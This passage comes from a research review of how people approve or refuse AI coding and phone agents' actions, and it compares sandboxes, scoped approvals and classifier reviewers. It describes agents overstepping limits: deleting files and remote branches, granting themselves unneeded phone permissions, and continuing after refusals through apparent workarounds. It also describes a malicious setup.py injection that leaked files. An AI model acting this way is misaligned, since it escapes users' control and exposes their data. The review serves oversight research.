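A simplified version shows how the spacing depends on the error rate. Assume that all steps are alike and errors are rare. If a check takes *c* seconds, inspecting a step takes *d*, redoing one takes *r*, and each step goes wrong with probability *e*, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

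√(2*c* / (*e* × (*d* + *r*))).

With *c* = 10, *d* = 5 and *r* = 15, an agent should stop for a check about every 3 steps if it gets one step in ten wrong, and about every 32 steps if it gets one in a thousand wrong. Making the agent 100 times more reliable only makes checks 10 times less frequent, because a longer stretch of work takes more effort to search and redo.

Zhou and colleagues tested the full model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early, but rose slightly when it came late. People also spent 38% less time on each scheduled check because they had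 fewer steps to think about.

The experiment gives some support for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions, but it compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, not with approval of every step. It also measured time rather than how many errors people caught. The model assumes that people recognize an error whenever they check, although participants in the pilot study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. It also assumes that the agent can redo the work. That is reasonable for a shopping cart but not for an email already sent, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

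### Catch rates and base rates compared

In the experiments that measured whether people caught dangerous or wrong items, the share of such items varied widely. For Anthropic's late group, the table counts the prompts up to and including the dangerous one.

| Experiment | Dangerous or wrong share | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | Under 2% | About 5% |
| Anthropic, all testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
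| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 50% | 45% with a short description, 76% with consequences stated |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 50% | 54% with either display |
| Yan, prompts that came from "ask" rules | 52% | 33% |
| Yan, automatic screening | 70% | 54% |

People caught by far the smallest share of dangerous requests in the experiment where those requests were rarest, as the rarity effect predicts. But the contrast depends entirely on that one experiment, Anthropic's, which differs from the rest in almost every other way. Its testers saw commands on an unfamiliar project while busy with a coding task. In the other experiments, the participants' main job was to judge the agent's work.

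When half of all requests in the invoice experiment were unsafe, people caught 45% to 76% of the unsafe ones, depending on what the display showed. That 31-point range is as wide as the gap between Anthropic's testers and the people who saw the short description. A less informative display, lower stakes or a harder task could therefore account for the low catch rate among Anthropic's testers, even if the rarity of unsafe requests had no effect.

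In the remaining rows, catch rates don't rise with the base rate. In Yan's experiment, where people judged the same seven cases of overreach, the catch rate was highest when overreach made up the smallest share of prompts. This is weak evidence against the rarity effect, because the effect appears in visual-search experiments mainly when targets are much rarer than 39%. People may also have judged the assistant's actions relative to one another, so that buying travel insurance seemed harmless next to reading private messages.

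A field experiment on data labeling gives better evidence that rarity affects judgments of this kind. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeled items in blocks with different shares of targets, including 10% and 90%. As targets became more common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one of the experiment's two versions, people missed more than half of the targets in the 10% block, and combining more people's judgments did not reduce those misses.

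The same problem would arise if several people voted on an agent's request. Suppose three reviewers each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, independently of one another. If blocking a command takes two votes, together they catch only 5%. If a single refusal is enough, they catch 35%, but they also stop many more harmless commands.

### An experiment to separate rarity from repetition

Anthropic's design can't separate the effects of rarity and repetition, even if the company randomized the command's position, because a tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts has also learned that danger is rare. An experiment could separate these effects by varying rarity and repetition independently.

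Every participant would answer 100 prompts from a coding agent. For half of the participants, one of the 100 commands would be dangerous, and for the other half, 30 would be. Everyone would see the same test command, either as the 11th prompt or as the 71st. The researchers would randomly assign the share of dangerous commands and the position of the test command. They would need to give participants a sense of how common dangerous commands are beforehand, because ten harmless prompts are too few to show whether danger is rare. A practice session the day before could do this without revealing the purpose of the study. It would add repetition, but equally for everyone.

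If only repetition matters, people will catch the test command less often in the 71st position than in the 11th, whether danger is rare or common. If only rarity matters, they will catch it less often when danger is rare, in either position. If both matter, people who see the command late and have rarely seen danger will catch it least often.

Participants who see 30 dangerous commands also get more practice at refusing, which could keep them from getting into the habit of pressing "yes". To control for this, another group could see one dangerous command and 29 harmless ones that they have to refuse for an ordinary reason, such as the command using the wrong folder. If this group catches the test command as often as the group that sees 30 dangerous ones, the catch rate depends on how often people refuse rather than on how rare dangerous commands are.

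The researchers should also record how often people refuse harmless commands. If the rarity of harmful commands only makes people demand more evidence before refusing, they will refuse fewer harmless commands too, and they will still be just as able to tell harmful commands from harmless ones. If they have stopped reading the commands, that ability will decline.

The experiment would need about 106 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 17% and 5%. The four main groups would require 424 people, well under half the number Anthropic hired.

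## What users and incident reports say about approving agents

Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, but the company didn't report why they approved the rest. Interviews, surveys and public accident reports offer some reasons, although they are a poor guide to how often people make mistakes.

### How developers say they answer prompts

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from coding agents. They then surveyed 115 practitioners. Eight said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and the other 107 answered the questions about permissions. People could choose more than one answer.

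| What people said | Share of 107 |
| --- | --- |
| They pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| They refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked | 22.4% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

The first two answers are somewhat inconsistent, since at least 24 people said they paid close attention to permissions but didn't say they read requests carefully. Some of them may look only at the file name or the command, which can be enough for a familiar request. Whatever the reason, the share of users who seem careful depends heavily on how the question is worded.

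Interviewees gave reasons for some of the carelessness. One person worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. The same person said there were too many to go through, and paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment. Another said having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool, and a third approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. These accounts fit habituation, limited capacity and the effort of paying attention, and the first interviewee's account shows that several causes can affect one person.

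Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long record of approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than what the user wants. Software that learned a user's preferences from those approvals would learn to repeat the careless ones.

A larger survey suggests that many developers who review code carefully still approve agents' actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

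Code review habits may not carry over to approvals, because a code reviewer can study a finished change and return to it later, while someone approving a command has to predict what it will do, often in the middle of other work. Still, developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets.

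The 64% also includes some reasonable behavior. The action people most often approved without close review was access to the internet or connected tools (36%), and the least common was reading secrets or other sensitive files (21%). Someone who lets an agent look up documentation without studying each request isn't necessarily careless.

### When people say they look more closely

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% with unexpected requests. Many also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%).

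Such limits work only if the user notices when a request crosses them. A developer who approves file access requests without reading them closely could let an agent read a password file, even if they believe they would never allow it.

*Looks Fine to Me* describes interviews with 12 people, including students and professionals, who regularly used generative AI for programming, writing and other work. They said they checked its output less when the stakes were low, time was short, the task was dull or the AI had done well before. One person would not directly use AI output for a high-priority task but accepted it more readily for minor ones. These answers are roughly what the economic account predicts.

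Some of the 12 people knew they were checking too little, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others noticed only afterward. One said they might not realize it when very busy, and another became more careful after finding that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. If people recognize a lapse mainly when something visibly goes wrong, they can't report lapses that had no visible result.

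The researchers asked participants to recall times when they accepted output without checking it carefully, so the interviews show what such lapses are like but not how common they are.

Knowing about incidents doesn't seem to make people more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of developers who didn't know of any. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

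A failure in one's own work may have more effect, though perhaps not for long. The coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* included tasks with silent defects, which passed the required checks. People fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after one with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

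### When the user refuses

An agent can't tell from a bare "no" what the user objected to. Suppose it asks to delete a folder of old test data and the user refuses. The user may have wanted to avoid only that command, in which case the agent can sensibly move the files elsewhere. But if the user wanted the data left alone, moving the files would ignore the refusal.

One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee believed the agent had found a workaround but couldn't tell whether it was consistent with the refusals.

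This is one person's recollection, and the agent may have found an acceptable alternative. Whatever happened in that session, a refusal in the usage data doesn't show that the user prevented the outcome they objected to.

### Comparing what people say with what they do

Studies of other security behavior give good reason to doubt people's accounts of how careful they are. In *Evaluating the Information Security Awareness of Smartphone Users* (2019), almost 60% of people who said they were unlikely to enter personal data on a pop-up web page did so on the researchers' test site. In *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022), 55 IT professionals said that how long ago a website's certificate had expired affected how much they trusted it, but only 36 of them had inspected the certificate.

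In the 2012 Android study, the share of people who said they had looked at an app's permissions was about the same as the share who looked when researchers were watching, so people don't always exaggerate. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared survey answers with recorded behavior for 122 people over six weeks. The answers were related to behavior for only a few activities, mostly ones that require a specific, regular action. Reading a prompt in the middle of another task is probably not one of them, since people have little reason to remember how closely they looked.

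*Asking for a Friend* (2018) adds that people shape their answers to suit their audience. Developers know they are supposed to read permission requests, so the share who say they read them carefully, 47.7%, is probably higher than the share who do. None of these studies recorded how the same developers answered real prompts, so the size of the gap is unknown. The 47.7% also can't be compared directly with the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, because someone can read a command carefully and still miss the danger.

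The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people's ratings of their own thoroughness can be more informative than their confidence ratings. People were nearly as confident in the final code when they missed a silent defect as when they caught one. They missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. But they seemed to know when they had been more thorough than usual. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed another rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on average, on the task where they caught it. Comparing thoroughness ratings between different people revealed much less.

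By this logic, the one-third of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey who said they had become less careful over time may deserve more trust than the half who said they read carefully, because they were comparing themselves with their own past behavior. However, the experiment's participants rated themselves right after each task, while the survey respondents had to think back over months.

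The samples are another weakness. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. Wu and colleagues offered participants six dollars and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other unreliable responses. Neither survey can give a precise figure for developers in general.

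### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Most came from GitHub, where users report software problems to developers. The paper identifies problems with the model in 168 reports, with the software around it in 218 and with the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. Many reports had more than one cause.

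Of the 105 reports, 80 involved automatic approval, where the user had arranged for actions to run without a prompt, and 31 involved prompts that didn't give the user enough information. Six reports must therefore have involved both.

Some users seem to have turned prompts off because narrower settings failed. In several reports, the agent kept asking for permission after the user had chosen to allow similar actions. According to one report, this pushed people toward the setting that disables all prompts. Counts of how often people use blanket permissions can't show whether they wanted to keep some control but found that the software ignored their rules.

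The clearest example of an uninformative prompt is a request to run `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine because many Python projects use a file of that name to install their software, but the prompt shows only the file's name, not the code that Python will run.

If the file contains code that copies private documents and sends them to a stranger, approving the command approves that too. The agent's software checks the command before it starts and normally doesn't prompt the user again for each action the script takes, although a sandbox may block some of them. The example is based on a case in which an attacker used file names to trick GitHub Copilot's agent into running a malicious `setup.py` that sent system files to the attacker's server.

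Opening the file first would help, but the script may load other files that the user also has to read. The same problem affects `cargo build`, a standard command for building Rust programs. If a project relies on a malicious package, building the project can run a hidden script that reads the user's private keys. In another report, Codex displayed only the first of several linked commands, so the user couldn't tell from the prompt what the rest would do.

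Other users approved prompts without reading them. One said that Claude had repeatedly deleted configuration files with `rm -rf`, which removes files without asking for confirmation, and that they had approved the command each time.

These reports don't show how often approval fails, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of them, but we can't judge how dangerous it is from that figure without knowing how often people use it. About a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with prompts off, but comparing the two figures doesn't show that automatic approval is safe, because the reports also cover other products and an earlier period. People also seldom report a prompt that worked. In the collection's one such report, Copilot proposed deleting a whole folder when the user had asked it to move a file, and the permission prompt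 prevented the deletion.

Not all of the 105 reports describe accidents. Of the full 290 reports, the researchers confirmed harm in 158, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a flaw with no demonstrated harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, records such cases separately because an attack can be possible without having harmed anyone.

The researchers also had to judge causes from public accounts, which an AI agent helped them label. They were developing a file system that shows users what a command has changed, so they had some reason to look for missing information. The accounts can also be unreliable. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of similar incidents, found two reports that people had drafted with AI and one that an agent had written.

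### Not looking and not being able to tell

Usage data shows an approval both when a user accepts `rm -rf` without reading it and when a user studies `python3 setup.py` and sees nothing wrong. Paying more attention to the prompt could have prevented the first mistake but not the second, and the second user would probably count as a careful reader in a survey.

The 43 missed defects in *Looks Fine to Me* show how much can go wrong even when people do look:

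| What people did | Missed defects |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge might not. People who relied on testing had to think of the right test, while those who read the code closely could spot the defect directly.

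These participants were checking finished code, and they knew that researchers were recording their screens and eye movements. Developers answering prompts at work have less reason to make an effort, so more of their mistakes probably come from not looking. Still, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes a similar weakness in ordinary work. Some of the developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct.

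## Alternatives to asking about every action

Reading the prompt carefully wouldn't have shown anyone what `python3 setup.py` was about to do. Some designers therefore try to make the question unnecessary instead of helping people answer it. The main approaches are to treat the user's own actions as permission, limit what the agent can access, predict what the user would say, or have another model decide. Each can reduce the number of prompts but leads to its own mistakes.

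### Treating the user's actions as permission

On a traditional desktop computer, a photo editor can read all of a user's files. When the user chooses a photo in the file picker, the window for selecting files, the editor receives only the photo's name and opens the file with the access it already had. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, proposed a change that users wouldn't notice. The editor would start with access only to its own files, the operating system would display the file picker, and choosing a photo would give the editor access to only that photo.

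Yee calls this "security by designation", because pointing at the file also grants the permission. The alternative, "security by admonition", is to warn people or ask them to confirm. People who pick a file know why the program needs it, but they may not know why when they get a prompt, because the program made the request. Yee advises designers to work out how the user asked for the action and attach the permission to that step instead of adding a prompt. For example, choosing a name from the system's address book could let an email program write to that person only, which would keep a virus from mailing itself to everyone.

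*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to cameras, location and other resources. In this design, the operating system supplies special buttons that developers place inside their apps. Pressing the camera button takes a picture and gives permission for it, so no prompt follows. An app can't alter or cover the button. The button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for a fifth of a second, so an app can't get permission by making it suddenly appear under someone's finger.

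The researchers examined 100 popular Android apps to find out how many could work this way. They found 143 uses of resources such as location, contacts and text messages. In 89 cases (62%), the app needed access only in direct response to a user's action. Another 23 required scheduled or permanent access, for features such as regular weather updates. The remaining 31 served advertising and other side purposes, or had no purpose the researchers could identify. The researchers estimated that 95 of the 100 apps could function without permanent access to any resource.

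These figures show that the design is feasible. Roesner and colleagues also surveyed 186 people using screenshots of apps, and most thought an app shouldn't be able to use a resource before they pressed the related button. But the researchers didn't test whether people who use such buttons grant less unwanted access than people who answer prompts.

Chrome has tried a related design on the web. A website can include a button, supplied by the browser, for sharing the user's location or turning on the camera. Clicking it still opens a permission prompt, but the user has asked for it. W3C's *Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024) explains why earlier measures weren't enough. Less intrusive prompts had lowered grant rates and kept people from doing things they wanted to do, and requiring a click on the page before a prompt hadn't filtered out much. Harbach's data show the same weakness, since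 people allowed only 27% of location requests that followed a recent click or key press. A click on a button marked "use my location" is much better evidence of what the user wants than a click elsewhere on the page.

The button also helps people reverse a refusal. According to Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element*, Chrome blocks a site's requests, initially for a week, after a user dismisses its prompt three times. The site's next request may fail without any message. Chrome for Developers' *Rethink web permissions* reports that the button reduced errors in video calls and helped people who had mistakenly refused camera or microphone access to turn it on. These results suggest that such buttons help people grant access when they want to, but they don't show that people also refuse more unwanted requests.

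This design is harder to apply to agents because the user acts before most of the decisions come up. Someone who presses a camera button has chosen a specific action, but someone who types "fix the failing test" has chosen only a goal. The model then picks the files, commands and websites, so most steps have no user action that could grant permission.

Yee foresaw a similar problem with search tools and disk utilities, which need so many files that nobody could pick them individually. Yee's solution was to let users give such programs access to the whole disk by installing them in a special folder. A coding agent has similar needs, but it also decides for itself what to do with the files. Users can still choose some important things directly:

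| Task | What the user could pick | What the agent would still choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a bug | The project folder | Which files to edit and which commands to run |
| Send a report | The file and the recipients | The wording of the message |
| Book a trip | The payment card and a spending limit | The flight and the hotel |
| Delete old versions of the code | The versions, from a list | The commands that delete them |

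The approach in the last row would have prevented a real mistake. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the user had ticked the branches on a list, the agent wouldn't have had to guess which ones to delete.

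Picking the branches is part of the task, so it takes almost no extra effort and users see no repeated dialog to habituate to. They also don't have to spot a rare bad request among many good ones. The new risk is that people will pick too much. Someone who gets tired of choosing folders might give the agent their whole home folder, much as users of prompts write a rule that allows every Python command. The agent would still have to ask a person for anything it discovers it needs along the way, such as a new software package or a password.

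### Limiting what the agent can reach

A user who starts an agent in a project folder has in effect chosen that folder as its workspace, and a sandbox can restrict the agent to it. Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands in October 2025. In internal testing, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025).

As Anthropic explains, a command in the sandbox can change files only in the current folder and can contact only approved servers. The sandbox needs both limits because a command with open network access could send out any private keys it had read, and one with open file access could change system files and escape the sandbox. The operating system applies the limits to every program that a command starts, including scripts the user has never looked at, so a malicious `setup.py` could run but couldn't send anything to its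 author's server. If a command needs something outside the limits, the user gets a prompt.

An 84% cut leaves 16 of every 100 prompts. If one of the original 100 was dangerous and is among those 16, the base rate of dangerous prompts rises from 1% to about 6%. In that case the sandbox should help whichever explanation of approval fatigue is right, as should any filter that removes only harmless requests. But the 84% figure doesn't measure mistakes or show whether people read the remaining 16 prompts any better.

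In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 84%, because OpenAI counted all actions, including some that might not have needed approval anyway, while Anthropic compared the number of prompts with and without a sandbox. Both figures indicate that most of what a coding agent does can stay within fixed limits.

The sandbox shifts the risk from mistaken approvals to harm within its limits, where nobody is asked to approve the agent's actions. An agent can still damage the project it is working on, or send data it can read to a server on the approved list. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The program's file-editing tools and connections to outside services run unsandboxed unless the user runs the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

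In March 2026, Anthropic called sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new capability. The prompts that remain are often routine. Trębacz and colleagues complain that agents can't stop every few minutes to ask whether they may contact google.com. If most of the remaining prompts are like that, users can become habituated to them too, or switch the sandbox off.

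### Reusing an approval within limits

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend toward two extremes. Some give users a lot of control through frequent prompts, and others use automatic review that users can't inspect and can do little to adjust. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise called ConLeash, which reuses an approval only for actions within that approval's limits.

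For each tool call, ConLeash records four properties: where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. It allows a new call without asking if the call is no broader than an earlier approval on any of the four. Otherwise it asks the user and lets them choose how broad an approval to give. For example, if an agent wants to search a sales folder for a price list, the user can allow searches of that file only or of the whole folder. If they allow the whole folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the home folder raises a new one. An ordinary "always allow" for the search tool would have permitted the home folder search too.

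Users can also state absolute rules in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to anyone external. ConLeash blocks actions that break these rules, whatever the user has approved before.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls written by a language model, and it flagged all 1,440 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. The researchers derived the correct answers by simulating the same kind of consent process that ConLeash uses. The test therefore shows that ConLeash applies its own rules accurately, but it doesn't show whether those rules match what people want.

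They also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. Of 1,435 tool calls, the researchers counted 291 that went beyond what the user had approved, and ConLeash detected 278. Claude Code's auto mode stopped only six of those. Auto mode looks for actions that are risky in themselves and isn't designed to track what the user has already approved, so Li and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a failure. Tracking approvals can also interrupt users more. If each of the 278 calls had led to a prompt, users would have seen an average of between five and six prompts per session, and many of the calls may have been harmless.

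Sixteen people then tried both ConLeash and an ordinary dialog with "allow", "deny" and "always allow". They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary dialog. ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls through because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

People seem more willing to give lasting permission when the permission is narrow. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. A narrow permission limits the damage from that habit. However, the main results cover which options people chose, not how many of the planted escalations they refused. A user who clicks without reading could choose the broadest option each time and soon have little protection left.

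ConLeash reduces repetition and workload, and the remaining prompts concern something new. Its errors come mostly from the language model that describes each call. A description that is too strict causes a needless prompt, while one that is too loose may let the call run without a prompt. ConLeash also can't handle some limits, such as permission "for today". It failed to enforce three of the 48 rules that participants wrote, including "don't touch my photos", which was too vague.

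It is also slow. Li and colleagues report that the language model takes 4.69 seconds to describe each call, and checking the call against the rules then takes 8.2 milliseconds. In a session with 40 tool calls, that adds about three minutes, although storing descriptions for reuse would reduce the delay.

### Predicting what the user would say

Software could also stop asking questions whose answers it can guess. Android's runtime permissions already do this in a simple way, by applying a person's first answer about an app to later requests. Wijesekera and colleagues showed in 2017 that this guess is wrong more than a third of the time for people whose answers vary. Better prediction would therefore help most with people who consider each request separately, but they are also the hardest to predict.

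In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such answers for agents. They asked about 200 people to imagine training a personal assistant, and showed each person 20 situations in which it asked to share data, such as giving a tax service their Social Security number. People could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for that time only.

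The prediction system combines two methods. A language model receives the person's earlier answers, age, education and attitudes to privacy. A second program predicts the person's answers from those of people who answered similarly, much as an online shop recommends products, and passes its most confident predictions to the language model.

The combined system predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. A program that allowed everything would have scored 69%, the share of test answers that were "always". Without any of the person's earlier answers, the system scored 66.9%, slightly worse than allowing everything. Having the person's answers about one to four situations raised its accuracy to 77.7%. A new user therefore has to answer some prompts before the predictions are useful.

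The system granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse and refused 14.8% of those they wanted to allow. Across all 7,563 answers, that is about 350 unwanted grants and 780 unwanted refusals. People usually notice an unwanted refusal because a task fails, but they may never find out about an unwanted grant.

Predictions were worst for some of the most sensitive data. The system was always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59% accurate about payment details, mainly because it refused most requests that people would have allowed. It made no mistakes for about one person in eight, but was right only 49% of the time for one participant who shared freely in some areas and refused in others.

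One remedy is for the system to answer a request only when it is confident in its prediction. With a strict confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the system answered only 25.9% of the requests. That would remove some easy and repetitive prompts, but a user who got 40 requests a day would still have to answer about 30.

Even these results probably overstate how well the approach works, because the test included only "always" and "never" answers. On average, people gave one of those answers for about 45% of requests, and for the other 55% they wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The test therefore covered only decisions that people were already willing to hand over, and it provides little evidence about the rest.

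Predicting people's decisions reduces repetition and reading time, but the predictions can at best match people's own judgment. In the same study, people agreed to share data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought a task needed it. Salerno and colleagues' warning about learning from careless approvals also applies to these mistakes.

### Having a second model review actions

A reviewing model can check whether an action is dangerous and whether the user's instructions cover it, rather than imitate the user's approval decisions. Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's automatic reviewer both work this way.

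Auto mode first lets some actions through without review, including reading files and editing those in the current project. Everything else goes to a classifier with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it wants to block an action, the second stage reasons about the case at more length and makes the final decision. The published error rates for the two companies are:

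| Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless or approved actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, first stage alone | 6.6% of 52 real cases of overreach | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 17% of the same cases | 0.4% |
| OpenAI | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach | 0.9% |

The second stage makes the classifier miss more dangerous actions, but Anthropic accepted that because it also greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are overreach. The first stage alone would stop about 93 of them and block about 8,500 harmless actions. With both stages, the classifier would stop 83 and block about 400 harmless actions. More than four out of five blocked actions would still be harmless.

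A human reviewer faces the same trade-off when danger is rare, as signal detection theory predicts, but the software's false alarms don't have to interrupt anyone. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. OpenAI reported that Codex found one after more than half of its reviewer's refusals.

The 17% is the more useful of the two miss rates because it comes from real work, but it is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. They therefore exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which a model may also find harder to detect.

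OpenAI's lower miss rate may reflect easier test cases rather than a better reviewer, because its cases were synthetic. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, a third of its miss rate on real overreach, although those two tests also covered different kinds of action.

The 0.9% also needs careful interpretation, because it is the share of user-approved requests that OpenAI's reviewer did not approve. If users approve some dangerous requests without reading them, a reviewer that refuses those requests scores worse than one that approves them. This makes the figure a poor measure of whether the reviewer's decisions are right, though it is a good measure of how often the reviewer gets in people's way.

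In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned. In other cases it gave too much weight to an earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

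These mistakes support Wang and colleagues' argument that only users know for certain what they want. They also suggest that the questions users still get should be about what they want. For example, a prompt could ask whether the user wanted this data deleted. Asking whether deletion is dangerous adds little, because a model can already detect that a command deletes data.

A model that sees only the text of a command has the same difficulty judging `python3 setup.py` as a person does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that saves the state of the workspace, runs the command in a sandbox and shows the reviewing model what the command did. If the model approves, the system keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state. Of a set of coding tasks with hidden dangers, 6.7% ended in harm with this system, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six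 others. The system can't undo anything that has left the computer, so the sandbox has no network access, even for commands that the model approves.

Automatic review removes the causes of fatigue by eliminating nearly all of the prompts. In auto mode, a person has to decide only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In OpenAI's snapshot, three of 10,000 actions reached the user. The user might read so few requests carefully, but any dangerous action that the reviewer misclassifies as harmless runs without a prompt.

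### Agents that answer permission prompts themselves

Both companies use a separate model to review the agent's actions. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this separation matters because the main agent is trying to finish the task and may treat an approval as another obstacle. A study of agents that operate phones shows that, without this separation, an agent can answer an app's permission prompt itself, because it taps buttons on the user's behalf.

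*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models on 67 phone tasks, such as setting an alarm or looking up a contact. At the third step of each task, the researchers inserted a realistic permission prompt. Some prompts asked for access the task needed, such as the microphone for a video meeting. Others asked for access the task didn't need, such as the microphone for a clock app, so that the user could stop alarms by voice. The researchers then repeated the tests with strict instructions to refuse anything unnecessary.

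| Model | Needed access granted | With strict instructions | Unneeded access granted | With strict instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 32% | 69% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96% | 53% | 56% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74% | 28% | 27% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 16% | 26% | 0% |

All four models granted needed access more often than unneeded access, so they weren't approving requests indiscriminately. But even the most cautious model granted a quarter of the unneeded requests. With strict instructions, the models refused nearly all the unneeded requests, but also most of the needed ones. A milder instruction to ask whether the task required the permission worked better for some models. With it, Gemini granted 94% of the needed access and 23% of the unneeded access.

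The models' answers depended heavily on whether a request seemed to belong to the task. In one test, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts in order to share music playlists, an odd reason for a calendar app to give. The four models together granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task, but in 43 of 56 during a calendar task, where the app's name matched the task. People make a milder version of this mistake when they refuse expected requests less often than unexpected ones.

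An "unneeded" permission isn't always harmful. Some users would like to stop an alarm by voice, but the researchers count allowing this as an error because the agent had no authority to decide for them. The prompts were also artificial, and newer models may do better. The researchers suggest using separate models to do the task and answer prompts, but they didn't test whether this helps.

An agent could also pass doubtful requests to its user. How much this would help depends on how well the agent can identify them. Under the strict instructions, the models turned down or avoided between 47% and 84% of the requests that their tasks needed. Asking the user about those instead would have brought back many of the prompts that people use an agent to avoid.
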